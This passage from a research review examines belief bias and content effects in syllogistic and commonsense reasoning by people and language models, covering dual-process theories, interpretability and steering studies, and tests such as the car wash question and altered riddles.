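| First answer, then final answer | Syllogisms | Base-rate problems |
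|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 48.1% | 56.7% |
| Correct, then correct | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| Wrong, then correct | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| Correct, then wrong | 3.6% | 3.2% |

The standard account correctly predicts that many people start and finish with the wrong answer. But people had already answered correctly the first time on 87.6% of the syllogisms they eventually got right (42.3 / (42.3 + 6.0)). The figure for base-rate problems was 74.8%. Neither the deadline nor the dots made correct first answers less common, and people were highly confident in the correct answers they kept.

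With only two options, some of the correct first answers could be lucky guesses. If first answers came only from belief and guessing, people would go against belief equally often whether or not logic agreed with it. But their first answers went against belief on 23% of the syllogisms where logic agreed with it and on 46% of those where logic opposed it. For base-rate problems, the figures were 8% and 33%. Guessing may therefore explain a fair number of the correct first answers to syllogisms, but validity, or something correlated with it, clearly made a difference.

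People may have been responding to something other than logic. Bago and De Neys turned valid syllogisms into invalid ones by swapping the second premise and the conclusion. "All dogs have four legs; puppies are dogs; so puppies have four legs" becomes "All dogs have four legs; puppies have four legs; so puppies are dogs". In the valid version, the conclusion ends with the same words as the first premise. A person who accepted conclusions only because of this match would get every problem of this kind right. The cue in the base-rate problems is even simpler, because a person need only choose the group with the larger number. Evans and colleagues had controlled for a similar cue in their third experiment, but their participants had no deadline.

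Participants may also have had more than three seconds to reason. The three seconds began when the conclusion appeared. By then the first premise had been on the screen for four seconds and the second for two, so participants could already have started to combine them. The memory task made doing so harder but may not have prevented it.

### Competing intuitions

Bago and De Neys proposed a hybrid model in which fast processing produces both a logical intuition and a belief-based one. In this model, how well someone reasons depends on the relative strength of the two intuitions. People can also reason slowly, but they don't always need to do so to reach the logical answer.

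De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, developed the idea into a theory of when people start and stop deliberating. He began with a problem in the standard account, which holds that slow reasoning should step in when the fast answer conflicts with logic. If only slow reasoning can work out the logical answer, a person must already have reasoned slowly before they can notice the conflict. The problem disappears if both answers are available as intuitions.

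In De Neys's theory, each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1 that can change over time. Writing I₁ and I₂ for the two strengths, he suggests measuring uncertainty as

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and proposes that people deliberate while U is above some threshold. Take the argument about whales, and suppose the threshold is 0.7. If the belief-based intuition that the conclusion doesn't follow has strength 0.8, and the logical intuition that it does has strength 0.3, then U is 0.5. The person rejects the argument without further thought, though perhaps with a slight doubt. Someone with a stronger logical intuition, say 0.7, has an uncertainty of 0.9 and starts to deliberate. If deliberating lowers the belief-based intuition to 0.3, U falls to 0.6, and the person stops and accepts the argument. Deliberation can go the other way too, by finding excuses for the belief-based answer.

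One prediction is that people who give the belief-based answer still sense a conflict. Many studies have found that these people are slower and less confident on conflict problems than on others, although De Neys acknowledges that some studies have found no effect.

One objection to the two-response experiments is that some deliberation slipped into the first answers. De Neys replies that the earlier evidence for the standard account came from the same methods, usually with either a deadline or a memory task but not both, and that harsher conditions typically don't change the results. But he concedes that nobody can settle the matter this way. Dual-process theories don't specify how much time or mental effort separates intuition from deliberation, so a defender of the standard account can always say the conditions weren't harsh enough. Deliberation also helps somewhat. In a large study by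 Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), limiting it reduced accuracy on a range of reasoning problems from about 62% to 52%. Other critics, such as Dunn, would drop the distinction between two kinds of thinking altogether.

De Neys thinks logical intuitions mostly come from practice. Schoolchildren, for example, at first compare fractions slowly and later see at once which is larger. A fast, correct answer to a syllogism might therefore come from a practised rule, but it might also come from a remembered pattern of argument or a surface cue.

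### Judging an argument valid or merely strong

If people process logic and belief differently, their judgments should also depend on whether they are asked about logic or belief. A strong argument, unlike a valid one, only has to make its conclusion plausible. In the simplest single-process theory, people judge every argument on one scale of strength and require more strength to call it "valid" than to call it "strong". If this theory is right, an argument judged more valid than another should never be judged less strong.

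Lance Rips found in 2001 that people rank arguments differently when asked about validity than when asked about strength. People asked about validity preferred the step from "Jill rolls in the mud and Jill gets clean" to "Jill rolls in the mud", which is valid but describes something odd. People asked about strength preferred the step from "Jill rolls in the mud" to "Jill rolls in the mud and Jill gets dirty", which is invalid but sensible. Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, suggested that people could still be using a single scale for both judgments if those judging strength drew on more background knowledge, such as the fact that mud makes you dirty, and so were in effect judging different arguments.

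They therefore removed the useful knowledge, replacing "rolls in the mud" with phrases like "does D". Forty students judged whether each argument was valid and another forty whether it was strong. Those judging validity accepted 89% of the valid arguments and 22% of the invalid ones. Those judging strength accepted 93% and 55%. A lower threshold can explain why the second group said yes more often, but it shouldn't change how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. A standard measure of that ability, d′, is the distance between the average strengths of valid and invalid arguments, in standard deviations. It was 1.68 for the students judging validity and 0.93 for those judging strength.

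A second experiment, with 96 people and arguments about familiar categories, gave a similar result. People judging validity accepted 92% of the valid arguments and 24% of the invalid ones. People judging strength accepted 88% of the valid arguments and 57% of the invalid ones. If strength follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of argument, people with a threshold low enough to accept 57% of the invalid arguments should have accepted about 99% of the valid ones, not 88%.

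This is good evidence against a single scale with a movable threshold, but a single process could still weigh different features of an argument depending on the question. The second experiment also showed signs of association in both groups. "All birds have property C, so all robins have property C" is as valid as the same argument about penguins, provided you know that both are birds. People asked about validity accepted 94% of valid arguments about typical members of a category, such as robins, and 89% of those about atypical members, such as penguins. People asked about strength accepted 90% and 85%. Asking about validity made people better at recognising it, but how typical the examples were still influenced their answers.

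### Does logical reasoning use the language system?

All these experiments present arguments in words, so people might be reasoning with the same mental machinery they use to understand sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, using brain scans and studying two patients who had lost much of their language.

They scanned 29 adults with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. To find each person's language areas, they compared activity during reading of sentences with activity during reading of lists of made-up words. Different subsets then did three reasoning tasks. Twenty-three people judged short arguments about blocks, with premises such as "If the block is large, it is blue". Some arguments used modus ponens, and others used the harder modus tollens, which goes from "if x then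 y" and "not y" to "not x". Half of the arguments had made-up words in place of real ones. Seventeen people worked out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and looked for the odd one out among geometric patterns.

If the language areas do the reasoning, their activity should increase when the reasoning is harder. Reading sentences raised their activity by 1.55 units (percentage change in the signal) more than reading made-up words did. Activity was almost the same for modus tollens as for modus ponens (a difference of −0.04 units), although people found modus tollens harder. The geometric patterns had no reliable effect, and discovering a number rule changed activity only slightly compared with applying a known one.

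Discovering number rules and solving the harder pattern problems did activate other areas, which belong to a network involved in many demanding tasks. Modus tollens didn't activate that network, but it did activate a separate set of frontal and parietal areas. This gives some support to the idea that induction (here, finding a general rule from examples) and deduction use different processes. However, the induction task used lists of digits and the deduction task used sentences, so the materials might also explain the difference.

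The two patients, men aged 50 and 78, had severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. They had great difficulty with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where you can work out who splashed whom only from the grammar. Yet one worked out 39 of 40 number rules and the other 19 of 25, and neither score differed significantly from those of healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of completing geometric patterns, they scored 26 and 25 out of 30, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

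The scans and the patients' results are strong evidence that adults can do some kinds of logical reasoning without the language system. The evidence is weaker for deduction from sentences. The patients couldn't take the test with blocks because it requires reading, and the pattern problems mix deduction with guessing the rule. In the scans, both kinds of argument activated the language areas much more than rest did, as reading would. If those areas contributed equally to modus ponens and modus tollens, comparing the two would not reveal it. Kean and colleagues note that two patients are very few, that scans may miss brief activity, and that people might still need language to learn to reason.

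The study also does not establish what the reasoning areas do. Kean and colleagues list several possibilities, including mental simulations of the situation, templates drawn from past experience, and symbols that people manipulate by rules of inference. Only the last is formal inference in the sense used here. The arguments about blocks do not set belief against logic either, since people have no strong beliefs about whether a large block is blue.

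## Belief against logic in syllogisms judged by language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human belief bias along with human knowledge. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) was an early test of this. Its models, which include GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are now old. The researchers wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have seen them in training, and gave the same problems to people.

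The first and easiest of the three tasks was to complete an inference such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The two options were "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows from the premise, and "seas are bigger than puddles", which is true in reality. The second task was to judge syllogisms, and the third was the Wason selection task, which required choosing exactly two cards. In the first two tasks the content was believable, unbelievable or made of nonsense words. The Wason rules were realistic, arbitrary or nonsense.

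The models' errors resembled people's in several ways. In the easy task, content had no significant effect on accuracy for people or models. On syllogisms, people and all the models did better when belief and logic agreed. The strongest tendency was to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed, while nonsense conclusions produced only a slight tendency to answer "valid". Even among syllogisms of the same kind, those harder for people tended to be harder for the models. On the Wason task, realistic rules helped people and three of the five models, with weaker evidence for the other two. The models generally did better than people on that task, however, and gained more from realistic content.

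### Newer models and chain of thought

By 2025 the best models made almost no mistakes on syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 models 40 syllogisms in four versions each: the original, one with nonsense words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6% right and gave the same verdict on all four versions 99.0% of the time. Six models scored above 95%, but five scored below 70%. Larger models did not always do better. GPT-OSS-20B got 99.5% right, while Llama 3.3 70B, with more than three times as many weights, got 69.8%.

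Poddar and colleagues also report that the models were on average 10.8 percentage points more accurate when belief and logic agreed, but this figure is a poor measure of belief bias. They count nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so their set has 64 invalid arguments with "unbelievable" conclusions and only 20 with believable ones. A program that always answered "incorrect" would get 78% right where belief and logic agree (64 of 82) and 26% where they conflict (20 of 78). It would show a bias of 52 points even though its answers didn't depend on the arguments. Llama 3.2 3B has the largest bias in the study, 47 points, and it accepted only 16% of the valid arguments.

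Their step-by-step prompt still asked for a one-word reply, so it is weak evidence about chain of thought. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, by Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, has better evidence. They tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights, first asking for only "valid" or "invalid" and then letting the models reason in writing before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

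| Kind of argument | Qwen2.5-32B, bare answer | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen2.5-7B, bare answer | Qwen2.5-7B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Valid, implausible | 61% | 93% | 29% | 71% |
| Invalid, plausible | 68% | 87% | 81% | 93% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

They measure the content effect (CE) by averaging two differences in accuracy:

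CE = ½ [(valid plausible − valid implausible) + (invalid implausible − invalid plausible)]

A model scores 1 on this measure if it judges by plausibility alone and 0 if it ignores plausibility, even if it always answers "valid". With bare answers, Qwen2.5-32B scores ½ [(1.00 − 0.61) + (0.98 − 0.68)], or about 0.35. Chain of thought lowers this to about 0.10. Across the ten models, scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 with bare answers and from −0.01 to 0.15 with chain of thought, with every model getting at least 89% right. Only Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest bias to begin with, did not become less biased. So writing out the steps removes most of the belief bias in syllogisms, though some models keep a noticeable amount.

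### Belief bias in a system that uses a rule

The same table is evidence that a model can show a content effect and still apply a rule. When conclusions were implausible, Qwen2.5-32B's bare answers accepted 61% of the valid arguments and 2% of the invalid ones. When conclusions were plausible, they accepted 100% of the valid arguments and about 33% of the invalid ones. A model that went only by plausibility would have accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often. Validity raised the acceptance rate by 59 to 68 percentage points, compared with 31 to 39 for plausibility.

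Suppose a model combines logic and belief by computing a validity score V and a plausibility score P, each between −1 and 1, and answering "valid" if 2V + P is above zero. If an argument is clearly valid (V = 1), the model accepts it even when the conclusion is as implausible as possible (P = −1), because 2 − 1 = 1. If the argument is harder and V is only 0.3, the model rejects it for the same P, because 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Belief then biases the answer even if the model used a good rule to compute V. This would fit the easy task about puddles and seas, where Lampinen and colleagues found that content affected the models' confidence but did not significantly affect their accuracy.

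But V could also come from a surface cue, such as which combinations of "all", "some" and "no" usually appear in valid arguments, so researchers have looked at the models' internal computations.

### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for something like V and P inside their ten models. They recorded the vector at the last token before the answer, at each layer. They then averaged the vectors for all the arguments that the model called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

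validity direction = mean(called "valid") − mean(called "invalid")

To find what the model treats as valid, they used its own verdicts instead of the correct ones. They obtained a plausibility direction in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true or false.

To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, the researchers changed the vectors during a forward pass. They added the validity direction when the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". This had almost no effect in early layers but reversed nearly every answer in late layers. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgments of truth.

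The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) was about 0.5 to 0.64 in the two models the paper examines most closely. At 0.6, moving a vector ten units along the plausibility direction also moves it six units along the validity direction, so a plausible conclusion would push the model towards "valid". For comparison, the paper also derives directions for whether one term is broader than another and whether a request is harmful. Their cosine similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

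Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction while a model judged validity reversed many of its verdicts, and the validity direction similarly changed judgments of truth. In nine of the ten models, this intervention reversed more than three quarters of the answers in at least one layer. The content effect was also larger when the two directions were more similar. Over 57 combinations of model and prompt, an extra 0.1 of similarity went with an extra 0.056 of content effect, after allowing for whether the model wrote a chain of thought.

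This is good evidence that the overlap contributes to belief bias, but the overlap doesn't fully explain it. Chain of thought greatly reduced the bias without making the directions measurably less similar. The written steps may make the validity signal strong enough to outweigh plausibility, as a larger V would in the example above. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-32B's vectors lay further from the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" after a chain of thought. Part of the overlap may also be a general direction for accepting things, since "valid" and "true" are both ways of saying yes. The comparison tasks don't rule this out, because "broader" and "harmless" aren't ways of saying yes.

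Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate validity from plausibility. They took the average vector during validity judgments, subtracted the average during plausibility judgments, and added one and a half times the result to a late layer of Qwen2.5-32B. The content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The intervention must therefore have created nearly as many errors as it removed.

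The paper suggests that models conflate validity with truth because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises. The text would then contain few arguments like the one about flying penguins, so training would do little to make a model distinguish the two.

### A mechanism that works on letters

Directions show where a model represents a verdict, but not how it reaches one. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) tried to trace the steps to an answer in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*. They mainly studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They had it complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the correct answer is C, and measured how strongly it preferred C to B.

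Kim and colleagues mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on the original text and on a version with one or more letters changed, then copied the output of one component from the first run into the second and checked how this changed the preference for C. The components that affected this preference form a circuit. Some attention heads, the separate parts of an attention step, favour B because "all A are" was followed by B earlier in the text. Others detect that B appears in both premises. Another head uses this to lower the score of B, and later heads carry C to the end of the text. Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction. The circuit alone restored the full model's performance, and removing it lowered performance. The circuit also worked when they replaced the letters with numbers, or "all ... are" with "each ... is".

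The circuit was still necessary when the syllogisms used real words instead of letters. It was sufficient on its own when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Other parts of the model, which seem to carry knowledge about the world, were affecting the result. Changing the subject of the argument confirmed this. Switching from pilots to teachers, for example, shouldn't affect the choice between "blond" and "people". Such changes had almost no average effect with letters, but with words they clearly weakened the preference for the correct answer, though the amount varied a lot.

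So GPT-2 Medium has a mechanism that works for any letters, but the model's knowledge of particular words interferes with that mechanism. This is another way a content effect can occur in a system that also responds to form. But the mechanism differs from the logical rule for syllogisms. If it lowers the score of the repeated term whether the premises use "all" or "some", it would also lead from "All A are B. Some B are C" to the invalid conclusion "all A are C". The task never allowed the model to reject an argument. The model also correctly completed only 67% of arguments of the original form, and only 4% of arguments of the form "All C are B. No A are B. Therefore, no A are C."

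Kim and colleagues found similar mechanisms in several other models with up to about 1.5 billion weights. One of these, Llama 3.2 1B, completed every argument about letters correctly, but only 81% of arguments with true premises and 70% of arguments with false ones. It's unclear whether much larger models reason the same way.

### Steering models away from the bias

Activation steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour without retraining it. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this on eight models with 1 to 9 billion weights in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. Their vector was the average activation for arguments that the model judged correctly minus the average for those it got wrong. When the models gave only an answer and the prompt had no worked examples, steering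 raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58% to 74% and of Llama 3.1 8B from 78% to 85%. But Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 85% to 83%, and two models didn't improve.

Pushing in one direction generally made models better on valid arguments, and pushing in the other made them better on invalid ones. The vector therefore seems to act mainly on response bias, which Dube, Rotello and Heit thought was the source of belief bias in people. Valentino and colleagues avoided this trade-off by choosing the direction separately for each argument. They stored activations from arguments labelled valid or invalid, found those closest to the new argument's activations, and used the majority label among them to choose the direction. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy, which the fixed vector hadn't improved, rose from 78% to 93%, though Qwen 2.5 3B's stayed at 85%.

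Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, applied a similar method to syllogisms in English and nine other languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on English arguments only to predict whether an argument is valid. The method then moves the activations towards the average for the class the probe predicts. The table shows accuracy in English, then the average for the other languages.

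| Model | Model alone | Probe | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78% / 65% | 97% / 87% | 97% / 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% / 67% | 97% / 92% | 90% / 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% / 60% | 93% / 81% | 92% / 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% / 58% | 92% / 83% | 87% / 77% |

The probe was much more accurate than the models' own answers, even in languages it wasn't trained on. The activations therefore contain information about validity that the models don't fully use. But the steered model never did better than the probe, whose output determines the direction of steering, so steering may mostly make the model reproduce the probe's classification. The probe might also rely partly on familiar sentence patterns, because all the arguments come from 24 logical schemes. When Maraia and colleagues reworded the English arguments, Qwen's accuracy with steering fell from 97% to 89%.

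They also trained networks to turn the activation for an argument about flowers and plants, for example, into the activation for the same argument about X and Y, which is closer to what binding variables requires. On Qwen, this worked about as well as the simpler method, but one version lowered Llama's English accuracy to 51%. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that steering towards abstract representations can reduce errors caused by content. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) instead passes syllogisms to a theorem prover, which decides whether they are valid in place of the model.

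### When following the form gives a bad answer

All this work treats any influence of content as an error. But consider the following argument:

> Anne is in either Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden. Anne is not in Sweden. Therefore, Anne is in Stockholm.

The argument above has the valid form "P or Q; not Q; therefore, P", but anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden will reject its conclusion. In *RULEBREAKERS*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025) generated 12,800 arguments of this kind, some of which use a form of modus tollens. They paired each with an ordinary argument by changing the country or category. If the argument above mentioned Germany instead of Sweden, its conclusion would be acceptable. They cite earlier experiments in which people typically rejected the first kind of conclusion and accepted the second.

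Chan and colleagues gave seven models from 2024 these arguments and asked for one-word answers. A model got a pair right only if it rejected the first conclusion and accepted the second, so random guessing would get 25%. The best model, Llama 3 8B, got 61%. Gemma 2 27B got only 7% and GPT-4o also did poorly, although both accepted every ordinary conclusion. Chan and colleagues had removed the places that any model failed to locate, so ignorance doesn't explain the errors. The six models whose probabilities they could examine were also less confident on average when they said "yes" to a bad conclusion than to a good one, so the relevant knowledge had some influence, but often too little to change the answer.

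Chan and colleagues suggest that the models apply logical rules too rigidly. That may be right, but every argument in this test has a valid form, so a model that always outputs "yes" would give the same answers as one that follows the rules. Telling them apart would require invalid arguments as well.

It's also debatable whether "yes" is wrong. Adding the fact that Stockholm is in Sweden makes the premises contradict each other, but the argument is still valid, because extra premises can't stop a conclusion from following. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including both "Anne is in Stockholm" and "Anne is not in Stockholm". The most useful reply is that the premises can't both be true, which a one-word answer doesn't allow. The question also varied between whether the premises "entail" the conclusion and whether they "support" it, and a careful person might answer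 the two versions differently.

Whether content should count therefore depends on the task. The plausibility of a conclusion shouldn't affect a judgment about whether it follows from certain premises, but it should affect a judgment about where Anne is. Content also matters before one applies any rule, when one works out what the sentences mean and which background facts to include. Translating the example as "P or Q" and "not Q" leaves out the fact that being in Stockholm means being in Sweden, and no rule applied afterwards can restore it.

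A model that had learned to ignore content completely would do worse on RULEBREAKERS. After Valentino and colleagues steered three models to reduce belief bias, accuracy on it fell from 92.0% to 85.6% for Gemma 2 9B and from 40.2% to 38.6% for Llama 3.2 1B, and stayed at 88.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's drop may not result specifically from ignoring content, since steering also lowered its accuracy on a separate deduction test from 62.2% to 52.2%.

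## The car wash question and altered riddles

Like the Stockholm argument, a question that spread online in February 2026 depends on an unstated fact. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), the person who first posted the question had tried it on four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and all four recommended walking.

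In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once, and 11 of the 53 answered correctly. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people who chose between the same two options, 71.5% correctly said to drive. Some of the others may have clicked without reading carefully.

Most of the wrong answers gave the reasons that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some of the right answers gave reasons that were no better. Two models from the company Perplexity recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than a short drive. In the ten later runs, one of these models made the same argument every time but recommended walking.

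A longer distance makes the question easy. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters*, 36 of 49 models still recommended walking. When the distance was 8,500 metres, in Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 8,500 meters*, 44 of 46 recommended driving. One of those 44, Amazon's Nova Lite, explained that walking so far would take too long and didn't mention that the car had to be there. At that distance, a model can get the right answer just by associating long trips with driving.

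### How the answer changes with distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much distance and the need for the car each affect the answer. They used seven models with downloadable weights, which let them read the exact probabilities. They made each reply begin with "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

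A positive score s means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". If s is 2, "walk" is about seven times as probable, because e² is about 7.4. Li and colleagues calculated s at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near.

In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop score. The table gives three examples. If the need for the car had determined the choice, the car wash score would have been below zero at every distance.

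| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Score at 10 m, car wash | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving, coffee shop | Same, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Needing the car lowers Qwen3-32B's score by 3.5 at 10 metres, which isn't enough to overcome its strong preference for walking short distances. Li and colleagues also tried trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop, for a total of 21 comparisons with the coffee shop. In every comparison, the correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80. They concluded that needing the car shifts the curve by a roughly constant amount but doesn't control the decision. Similarly, plausibility can bias a model's judgment of a syllogism, where belief and logic both contribute to a single score.

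GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred driving to a car wash 100 metres away. Its score also fell with distance, and Li and colleagues attribute its correct answers to a weak preference for walking in general. The result may not be stable, since Wunderlich found the same model answered correctly only once in ten tries.

The correlations don't establish a constant shift, because two curves can rise and fall together while the gap between them varies. Qwen3-8B's gap was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances. Requiring a completely flat curve would also be too strict. Someone who knows that the car must be at the car wash might still be surer about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres, because the longer distance is a second reason to drive. The six models that chose walking at short distances clearly fail the test, but GPT-OSS-120B's falling curve is weaker evidence of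 failure. The models also wrote no reasoning before answering, so these scores describe only their immediate answers.

### The same question without the constraint

A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it recommends driving for any errand. Asking the same model about going to the car wash to buy a gift card can help distinguish these explanations. If the first answer depended on the car being needed there, the second should be "walk".

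Li and colleagues built a test called CORE-100 from 100 pairs of this kind. The two versions of each question differ by a small edit that removes the constraint. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better option for each version and the edit changed which option was better. They then gave both versions to ten models seven times.

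Let pA be how often a model chooses the option that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and pR how often it chooses that option after the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

GPT-5.4 chose the constrained option 91.6% of the time when the constraint applied and 30.6% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.61. A model that always or never chose the constrained option would score 0, and a perfect model would score 1.

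With only the trick versions, GPT-5.4's accuracy would be 91.6%. Its accuracy over both versions is ½ (0.916 + 0.694), or 80.5%, so the trick versions overstate it by 11.1 percentage points. In general, the overstatement is half the difference between two error rates:

½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

Here pR is the rate of applying a constraint that isn't there, and 1 − pA is the rate of missing one that is. For GPT-5.4, half the difference between these rates is ½ (0.306 − 0.084) = 0.111. All ten models made the first error more often than the second, so scores on the trick versions alone overstate every model's performance.

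| | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 got every trick version right but ranked fourth in selectivity. The ten models' selectivity scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.88, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters' 0.87. The human figure is probably too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

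In practice, walking when the car is needed is a worse error than driving unnecessarily, because someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives to buy a gift card still gets it. A user may therefore prefer a model that is too cautious. But if caution explains the model's right answers, they aren't evidence that it noticed the constraint.

Most models still had trouble with questions like the original, in which an object has to be at the destination. On average they respected this kind of constraint 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did.

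Li and colleagues make no claim about what the models compute internally. Low selectivity is good evidence that the constraint doesn't govern a model's answers, but high selectivity is weaker evidence that the model is inferring its answers. A model could get the couch and lamp pair right by associating couches with vans and lamps with carrying by hand, without working out what the task requires.

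The same mistake can affect grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers and told it which constraint each pair was about. It rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without the constraint. When they left the constraint out of the grading instructions, it made no errors.

### Do better instructions help?

Jo tested whether instructions could fix the car wash error in Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no special instructions, the model recommended walking in all 20 trials. When instructed to describe the situation, task, action and result in turn, it correctly recommended driving in 17 of 20. When told about the user's car and where it was parked, it did so in only 6 of 20.

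In all 17 successes, the model had written that the task was to get the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it had described the task as getting the person there. According to Jo, the model already had the necessary information, but writing down the goal made that information part of the text from which it predicted the answer.

This only works if the model states the goal before it answers. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), gave the same four steps to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was then right in all 100 trials. But when the steps were part of more than 60 lines of instructions for an interview-coaching program, the model got 0 of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo thinks phrases in the longer instructions, such as "Lead with specifics", led the model to answer first. One reply began by recommending walking,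 then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

Jo did not test a version like the gift card question, so the first set of instructions might merely have made the model more likely to say "drive". Li and colleagues tested for this with three sets of instructions on four models, using both versions of each question. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Telling the models to think step by step changed selectivity by at most 0.013. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most salient thing in the question was missing, lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. It hardly affected results on the trick versions, but the model inferred nonexistent constraints far more often. However, three of the four models already answered more than 90% of the trick versions correctly, so these instructions had less room to help than Jo's did.

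Models don't always act on a problem they have noticed. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that encourage calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 did so 27.1% of the time, and another 44.0% of the time it pointed out the problem but carried out the request anyway. When asked about the relevant facts without the original task, models that had carried out a request could often supply them, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures.

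Wu and colleagues chose requests that had made a model fail, so these rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. They also didn't pair the requests with similar ones that are possible, so a model that suspected every request was impossible would do well on this test.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The usual explanation is that Sunday is the horse's name. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday.

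In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 riddles so that the obvious answer became correct. They gave the original and altered versions to nine models ten times each. They also had 100 people each answer three original and three altered riddles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
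| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones, while people did better. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. People looked for one in 63.3% of the real riddles and only 11.6% of the altered ones. The models also responded to the change, but not nearly enough. They looked for a trick in 82.7% of the real riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones.

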